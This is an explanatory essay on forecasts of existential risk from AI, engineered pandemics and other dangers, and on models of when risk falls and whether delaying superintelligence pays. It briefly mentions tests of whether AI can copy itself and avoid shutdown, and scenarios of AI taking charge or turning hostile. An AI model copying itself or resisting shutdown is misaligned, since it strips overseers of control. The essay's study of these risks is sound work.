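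*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides more evidence that debate does little to change forecasts. In April and May 2023, 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, debating and forecasting. The concerned group's median forecast for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying more attention to AI risk after GPT-4, so the debate itself changed even fewer minds than the medians suggest.

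The groups gave similar chances, 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group, that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. But the concerned group's median forecast for the year AI will displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore expected a delay of centuries between AI becoming very capable and AI taking charge. They generally assumed that the world changes slowly, that killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI, and that society would respond to danger. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans had driven many large mammals to extinction.

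The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Part of their disagreement is therefore about when the harm comes, but comparing the figures exaggerates how much, because the two questions covered different outcomes. The question about 2100 counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, while the thousand-year question also counted a 50% fall in population and a severe decline in well-being. Someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone, but thinks it may well make people miserable, would give a much higher answer to the thousand-year question even without expecting the harm to come later.

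The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides closer. One of the best candidates was whether METR or a similar group finds that AI can do dangerous things such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

### Epidemics and AI that matches virologists

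The timing of AI progress also affects the risk from other technologies, particularly biotechnology. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause an epidemic in 2028, accidentally or deliberately, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

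Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 reached it by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. If the higher rate applied from 2026 instead of 2033, the chance of at least one such epidemic in those seven years would be about 10% instead of 2%. Safeguards could offset much of the added risk. When the experts assumed that AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a flu virus, their median forecast was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies made their models hard to misuse and that suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

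But a test score may not be a good measure of the danger. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks, with or without help from mid-2025 AI models. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that 77 forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Virologists overestimated the novices the most. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered again lowered their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

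They gave their original estimate of 0.3% after AI had already matched the virologists on the test. The earlier study's experts had said that their estimate would be 1.5% if that happened. The two groups were mostly different people, and some may not have known about the result. Even so, the difference suggests that people do not always change their estimates as much as they said they would once an imagined event has happened.

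Newer AI could help novices more than the models in the trial did. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, warns that AI agents may reduce the expertise needed to use specialised biological software. Agents can already choose and operate some of these tools. These abilities are a reason to repeat the trial with current systems, but they do not show that novices would now succeed in a laboratory.

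### Losses from cybercrime

In the 2026 study, the institute's panel forecast how much people and companies will report losing to cybercrime in the United States. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Forecasters thought AI would make fraud more common through convincing fake videos and messages tailored to each victim.

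Reported losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025. The rapid forecast of $70 billion implies growth of only 22% a year, so the panel expected losses to grow more slowly than they recently had, even in a world where AI matches the best humans by 2030. This might be reasonable if defences improve, but it resembles the panel's forecast for time horizons, in which progress slows suddenly after the first year. Some panellists argued instead that AI favours attackers, because old computer systems and human behaviour are slow to change.

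### Why the forecasts are hard to check

Most forecasts of catastrophe can't be tested by waiting. Nobody would be left to compare forecasts of extinction if it happened, and survival would provide little evidence about which forecast was better. Suppose someone in 2022 was equally confident in the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100. If humanity survives the century, that person's confidence in the superforecasters should rise only from 50% to 50.7%, because both groups expected survival.

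Reciprocal scoring does not solve this. The participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower risks than the rest, with median probabilities of extinction by 2100 of 0.088% among the top superforecasters and 0.24% among the top experts. But these top groups contained only 16 superforecasters and five experts, and superforecasters outscored experts overall only because they were better at predicting one another. They belong to a fairly small community that often discusses forecasts, so a high score may mean only that someone knows what colleagues think. One participant also complained that there was hardly any debate, at least in their group, and that people put much less effort into their estimates than readers assume.

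Forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first survey about the laboratory trial, the median risk of a major outbreak was 0.3%, but a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The average would matter more than the median to someone deciding how much to spend on prevention, and a few high answers can make the average several times larger than the median. If five people answer 0.005%, 0.05%, 0.3%, 1% and 5%, the median is 0.3% and the average is about 1.3%.

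Forecasts on related questions are sometimes inconsistent. In July 2023, Metaculus forecasters estimated how likely each of several dangers was to be responsible if a global catastrophe happened. They gave 41% for AI, 33% for nuclear war, 27% for biotechnology, 5% for climate change and 3% for nanotechnology. These total 109%, which is impossible if each catastrophe has a single cause. The forecasters answered each question separately, so their answers did not have to total 100%.

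Some widely quoted estimates have no date. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei's estimate, which covers anything from severe misuse of AI to existential catastrophe. A 25% chance by 2035 would mean an average risk of about 2.8% a year, while a 25% chance by 2100 would mean about 0.4%. Nobody can turn his figure into a risk curve without a date and a clear definition of the outcome.

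In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who works on the institute's forecasting studies, argues that such forecasts are useful partly because researchers can track how they change. The forecasts can also show where people agree about what to do. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' and experts' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of eight, but both groups gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000 between different risks.

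## Whether risk falls after the breakthrough, and what delay changes

Most forecasts of catastrophe stop at 2100. If humanity gets safely through the arrival of powerful AI, the yearly risk could drop to almost nothing, stay about where it was, or keep rising as people invent more dangerous technologies. Which of these happens also affects whether a later breakthrough would be safer.

### Three shapes that fit the same forecasts

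The table extends the 2022 tournament's median forecasts of human extinction by 2100 (6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters) to the year 3000. It assumes that the yearly risk is constant until 2100 and then follows one of three invented patterns.

| Yearly risk after 2100 | Total by 3000, experts | Total by 3000, superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Drops to a hundredth of its earlier level | 6.7% | 1.1% |
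| Stays the same | 54% | 12% |
| Rises each century, to ten times its earlier level | 99% | 51% |

The experts' forecast for 2100 is six times the superforecasters', but changing the pattern can change the total even more. All three patterns fit the 2100 forecasts exactly, so we can't use those forecasts to tell which pattern is right.

Sepulveda-Jimenez reaches a similar conclusion with more elaborate models of the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years. One model has a period of high risk followed by safety. In another, civilisation moves at random between stages, and any of several dangers can end it. In the third, the risk depends on how technological capability and governance develop. Fitted to the tournament's extinction forecasts, the models give median chances of collapse from about 1% to about 49%, a wider range than the uncertainty within any one model.

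The 1% figure applies to a world that has already achieved alignment, meaning its AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. Part of the gap therefore comes from assuming that one of the main problems is already solved. Sepulveda-Jimenez also had to assume how the tournament's extinction forecasts relate to the chance of collapse, and the data barely changed that assumption.

### How quickly the yearly risk has to fall

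Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough, as *Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over the whole future. If H is infinite, the chance is zero.

Suppose that the hazard rate after t years is 1/(100 + t) a year. It starts at 1% and falls to 0.5% after a century and 0.1% after nine centuries, but its total over all time is infinite. The chance of surviving t years is 100/(100 + t), which is 10% for 900 years and 1% for 9,900 years. If the hazard rate is instead 100/(100 + t)², it also starts at 1% but falls to 0.25% after a century. Its total over all time is 1, so the chance of survival never drops below e^(−1), or about 37%.

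Even a very small risk eventually matters if it never goes away. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on a model of this kind, considers a risk that stops falling at 1 in 10,000 a year. The chance of surviving another million years is then about 1 in 10^43.

The risk could keep falling if humanity grows. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes a model in which disasters wipe out some populations while they are small, but others grow so large that hardly any disaster could kill everyone. Spreading into many independent groups has a similar effect. This protection is much weaker if disasters grow along with the population or strike many places at once, as a hostile AI might.

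Other species provide little reason to expect safety to increase with age. Biologists have found roughly constant extinction rates within families of species. Among foraminifera, a group of single-celled marine organisms, one analysis found that the extinction rate rose from 0.08 per million years for species one million years old to 0.17 for those 40 million years old. In data on marine plankton, the rate may fall slightly with age. But humanity's main dangers come from its own technology, so its risk could change much faster in either direction.

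### The time of perils and the value of reducing risk

The time of perils is the hypothesis that existential risk is unusually high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan, who popularised the idea, thought that some civilisations learn to limit dangerous technologies in time and others destroy themselves.

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, examines how much this hypothesis matters to people who want to reduce existential risk. He starts from a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has value v, and each carries the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives the current century, it gets v and then faces the same prospects again. The expected value V of the future is therefore:

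V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Suppose that people can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting later centuries. This raises the chance of survival by f × r. Surviving is worth v + V, which equals v/r, so r cancels out and the reduction is worth f × v. Cutting the risk from 20% to 10% is worth half a century of human life, and so is cutting it from 2% to 1%. When the risk is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more of it, but the future that people save will probably be shorter.

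A fixed reduction in risk is worth less when the risk is higher. Lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a century if the risk is 0.2%, but only a two-hundredth of a century if it is 20%. Even lowering the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth only five-ninths of a century.

These values rise if later centuries are better or more populous, but high risk still keeps them low. If the value of a century grows with the square of its number, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. With a risk of 0.02% per century, the same proportional reduction is worth five million times as much as the present century.

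The time of perils changes this result because people who get through a short dangerous period can expect a very long future. If the danger lasts N centuries and the future after it is worth V_safe, reducing this century's risk by a fraction f is worth:

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V_safe

The first part is always less than one century's value, so the rest must come from V_safe. The table shows the value Thorstad finds for a 10% reduction, in centuries of human life, when the risk during the dangerous period is 20% per century.

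| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. People who think the risk is high usually do so because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail on how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. For example, uniting all countries would give decision-makers in a country with 5% of the world's population at most about twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction, because that country now bears about a twentieth of the harm. That falls well short of the required change.

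Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts natural risks at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Most of his 1 in 6 total risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and distance may offer much less protection from those.

Preventing extinction is still important, since a century of life for billions of people is worth a great deal. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is vastly more valuable than, say, reducing poverty. That claim is true only if the yearly risk stays extremely low for a very long time. A forecast of risk up to 2100 requires a much weaker assumption, because even a tenfold drop in yearly risk in 2040 would remove most of the danger in the remaining 60 years.

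### Whether aligned AI would end the danger

Thorstad leaves aside the argument that AI itself would end the time of perils. On this view, an aligned superintelligence would not be dangerous and could prevent pandemics, wars and the construction of hostile AI. McAleese assumes something like this when he treats superintelligence as a one-off risk, after which humanity has either suffered a catastrophe or become safe.

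Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, lists 18 premises that someone might need to accept in order to conclude that reducing existential risk is overwhelmingly valuable for this reason. Six concern how high the risk is now. Five concern whether aligned AI would greatly reduce it:

- Aligned AI can prevent other existential catastrophes.
- It can also stop anyone from building dangerous misaligned AI.
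- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- Nobody with bad intentions ever controls it.
- No unknown danger appears that it can't handle.

The other seven concern whether the long future would be good and how much moral weight it should have.

Several of these premises could fail even if AI becomes very capable. Defending against engineered viruses may be much harder than making them, in which case safety could require more surveillance than people would accept. Developers might also have to make an AI less capable to keep it aligned, which would leave it less able to deal with other dangers. An AI that follows its owner's instructions could still do enormous harm if the owner were a terrorist or a dictator.

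Bernard thinks it reasonable to assign a low probability to the whole argument, perhaps below 1%. If its 18 premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard offers these figures as illustrations and says they may be too low, since the premises are related and some may not be necessary. For example, an AI that can prevent every other catastrophe can probably stop a hostile AI too.

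The low total is also weak evidence about the risk curve, because most of the premises are about other things, such as whether animals will have good lives. For the five premises about reducing risk, the same calculation gives 24% if each is 75% likely, and 3% if each is 50% likely. The probability is higher if these premises tend to be true together. Bernard quotes one researcher who thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a state in which the risk stays very low. The expert panel's 2026 forecasts place half of this century's AI risk after 2050 even with rapid progress, which suggests that a typical panellist does not expect AI to bring safety quickly.

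The time of perils could also have no fixed length. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts to estimate how much risk biotechnology adds each year during this period. It assumes a constant yearly chance that the period ends, mainly because civilisation collapses for another reason or because AI transforms the economy. If that chance were 1% a year, the period would last a century on average, with a 37% chance of lasting longer. How long people live with the danger from biotechnology therefore depends partly on when AI transforms the economy.

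### Why richer societies might choose safety

An economic argument for a fall in risk does not depend on AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people become willing to give up more for safety as they get richer. Their model has a level of technology A, which grows steadily, and a policy choice x between 0 and 1. If x is 1, society uses its technology entirely for consumption. A lower x means that it gives up some consumption for safety, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. Consumption C and the hazard rate δ are then:

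C = A × x

δ = k × A^α × x^β

Here k is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous technology becomes as it advances, and β measures how well sacrifices reduce the danger. The model requires β to be greater than both α and 1. If α is 1 and β is 2, for example, doubling technology without changing x doubles the hazard rate. But if society halves x at the same time, consumption stays the same and the hazard rate falls to half its original level.

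Society's choice depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With γ at 1.5, doubling someone's consumption reduces the value of an extra dollar by about 65%. Poor societies therefore spend everything on consumption, and the hazard rate rises with technology. Richer societies value extra consumption less and have more to lose, so they start to spend on safety, and eventually the hazard rate falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found that pollution often follows one as countries get richer.

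In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main simulation, the hazard rate, or yearly chance of a human-caused catastrophe, is about 0.1% today, peaks at just under 0.2% about 25 years from now, and then falls. Humanity has about a 65% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the inputs to produce a clear peak at about that time, so the simulation is not a forecast of when risk will peak.

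The hazard rate also falls slowly. With Trammell and Aschenbrenner's inputs, it eventually drops by about 0.4% of its current value each year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. If γ is 1, the hazard rate falls roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for indefinite survival. If γ is below 1, it settles at a constant level and catastrophe becomes inevitable. They cite economic evidence that γ is above 1, but it comes from ordinary choices about income and saving, not decisions about extinction.

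Thorstad said an earlier version of this argument was probably the best one for the time of perils. One of his two main objections was that it treated consumption as the cause of the danger, whereas most people worried about existential risk blame technologies such as AI and engineered viruses. The 2024 model addresses this by making the hazard rate depend on technology.

His other objection, that real governments won't choose the best policy, is harder to answer. A country bears the whole cost of its safety measures but gets only part of the benefit, and politicians rarely gain votes by protecting people in the distant future. Safety measures can also be dangerous, since technology that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that their conclusions could change if policy is bad enough, and cite arguments that current policy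 is far from the best available.

### What faster growth does to total risk

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, faster technological progress raises the hazard rate sooner but reduces the total risk, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous level of technology. They calculate that jumping ahead by ten years today would raise the chance of long-run survival by about 0.7 percentage points. Stopping progress forever would make catastrophe certain in the model, because the hazard rate would stay above zero.

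Under their formula, explosive growth lowers the total risk of a given technological advance. At their normal growth rate of 2% a year, technology takes 25 years to grow by 65%, and if the hazard rate starts at 0.1%, the total risk over that time is about 3.2%. At 30% a year, the same advance takes 20 months and the risk is only about 0.2%. This assumes that 30% growth creates no danger of its own and that safety policy keeps up. A government that needs five years to pass a law could not respond within those 20 months.

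Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. Technology makes the world more dangerous, while safety measures improve with the square of elapsed time, regardless of how fast technology grows. If technology grows with the square root of time, the total hazard is finite and humanity may survive indefinitely. If it grows with time to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and catastrophe is certain. AI safety research could be like this if it depends on slow experiments or on people reaching agreement.

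They also consider transition risks from developing new technologies, which are closer to how many people think about superintelligence. The hazard rate then depends on the speed of progress raised to some power ζ. Without any safety policy, the effect of going faster depends on ζ:

- If ζ is below 1, going faster reduces total risk.
- If ζ is exactly 1, speed makes no difference, because each step carries the same risk whenever it happens.
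- If ζ is above 1, going faster increases total risk, for example because people attempt several dangerous steps at once and learn less from each.

With the best policy, going faster can reduce total risk even at higher values of ζ, once society has begun to pay for safety. In the main simulation, with β at 2 and γ at 1.5, the threshold for ζ rises from 1 to 5. This result depends on safety measures that protect against several dangers at once. For example, testing wastewater for viruses protects people from every laboratory in a city, but each laboratory still needs its own safety equipment. Nobody has measured ζ for AI, so the model can't show whether slower AI development would be safer.

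### When a delay is worth its cost

McAleese addresses the question more directly by comparing the risk that a one-year delay of superintelligence would remove with the risk it would add. On the estimates given earlier, a year of safety research lowers the AI risk by one percentage point, while asteroids, nuclear war and similar dangers add only about 0.003%. The reduction is about 300 times the increase, and even a thousand-year delay would add about 3% in risk from those dangers.

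Other new technologies make delay riskier. Ord's estimate of an 8% risk per century from engineered pandemics and other future dangers is about 0.09% a year. That is less than a tenth of McAleese's figure for the yearly benefit of delay, but the danger could grow quickly if, for example, it became easy for anyone to make a deadly virus.

The total risk also depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose AI carries a 10% risk and other new technologies together carry 8%. If superintelligence arrives first and prevents the other dangers, the total risk is 10%. If it arrives last, humanity must survive both, and the total is about 17%. Letting the other technologies come first would be worthwhile only if the extra time reduced the AI risk from 10% to about 2%. But if aligned AI could not prevent the other dangers, humanity would face them in either order, and any reduction in AI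 risk would favour waiting.

McAleese would prefer to slow down all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones, an idea he takes from Bostrom. This would allow more time for AI safety research without exposing humanity to the other dangers first. But it would require international cooperation, which a war or a serious rivalry between major powers could easily prevent.

The best delay depends on how quickly the AI risk falls. If it falls by the same percentage each year, as in Bostrom's paper on optimal timing, each year of waiting reduces it by less than the one before. Eventually, another year adds more risk from other dangers than it removes from AI. The table shows the delay that gives humanity the best chance of survival if the AI risk starts at 50% and aligned AI would end all other risks.

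| Other risk per year | AI risk falls by 2% of its value each year | AI risk falls by 0.5% of its value each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | about 290 years | about 880 years |
| 0.09% | about 120 years | about 240 years |
| 1% | about 20 years | no delay |

These delays are too long to be realistic plans, since nobody can count on safety research continuing at the same rate for centuries. The table is more useful for showing how much the best delay depends on the inputs. When other risks are low, slower safety progress makes the best delay longer, because it takes longer to make AI safe. When other risks are high, slower safety progress means waiting isn't worth it.

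The 2022 forecasts described earlier imply slower progress than McAleese's guess. The forecast risk falls from 60% if AGI arrives in the late 2020s to 50% if it arrives between 2040 and 2060, or a little under half a percentage point per year of delay. This decline is still about five times the 0.09% annual risk from other dangers, so a short delay would reduce total risk under these forecasts too.

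Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would also count the deaths that occur during a delay. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and an aligned superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. To benefit, a person must both live until the breakthrough and survive it. If the yearly loss from waiting is 0.75% and the AI risk falls by 2% of its value each year, the best delay is about 30 years. For an older person with a 3% chance of dying each year, the best delay is zero. Someone who gives equal weight to all future generations would accept a much longer delay, because a few decades matter little compared with the whole future.

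### A race between safety and catastrophe

So far we have treated the chance of an AI catastrophe as depending only on when AI arrives. But researchers could still find a lasting solution to alignment after dangerous AI exists and before it causes a catastrophe. Carlsmith's chain of steps does not explicitly model which would come first.

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10%, ignoring the chance that researchers find a lasting solution after the AI arrives. Suppose also that in the dangerous cases, each year after the AI arrives has a 4% chance of catastrophe and a 2% chance of a lasting solution. The catastrophe then comes first about two-thirds of the time (4 out of 6), which reduces the risk from 10% to about 6.7%. If researchers also had ten years to work before the AI arrived, with the same yearly chance of success, the risk would drop to about 5.5%.

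A late solution helps much less if catastrophe follows quickly. If dangerous AI had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, allowing for the race between a solution and a catastrophe would only reduce the risk to 9.6%. The ten-year head start would then lower the risk to about 7.9% and matter more than anything researchers did afterwards. People who expect an intelligence explosion therefore have more reason to want a delay before the breakthrough than people who expect a slow change.

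If another catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, destroys civilisation first, AI can no longer do so. This lowers the estimated AI risk without making humanity safer, so a model of this kind should include the total risk as well as AI's share.

### When to spend money on safety

For a danger that already exists, acting early has a large advantage. Suppose that humanity faces a constant risk of 1% a year. Halving it now gives a 61% chance of surviving the next century. Waiting fifty years and then eliminating the risk completely gives almost the same chance, because humanity has to survive those fifty years at the full risk first. (Over longer periods, eliminating the risk is better.)

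Money for reducing a one-off danger, such as the arrival of superintelligence, can be spent at any time before the danger arrives. A donor who waits can earn interest, but superintelligence may arrive before the money is spent. If interest is 5% a year and the yearly chance of arrival is 7.5%, as the early forecast implies, waiting a year reduces the expected amount available before the breakthrough by about 3%. In the late forecast, the yearly chance over the same period is 1.25%, so waiting a year increases that amount by about 4%.

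How much the money can achieve also changes over time. McAleese expects safety research to become more useful as the breakthrough approaches, because researchers can experiment on systems more like the ones that will matter. That is a reason to save some money for later, even if AI may come soon. But a field can't use unlimited money well in the last year before the breakthrough, because new researchers need training and experiments take time. Someone with an early forecast should therefore spend much of the money now, particularly on training people, while someone with a late forecast can keep more of it until researchers understand the systems better.
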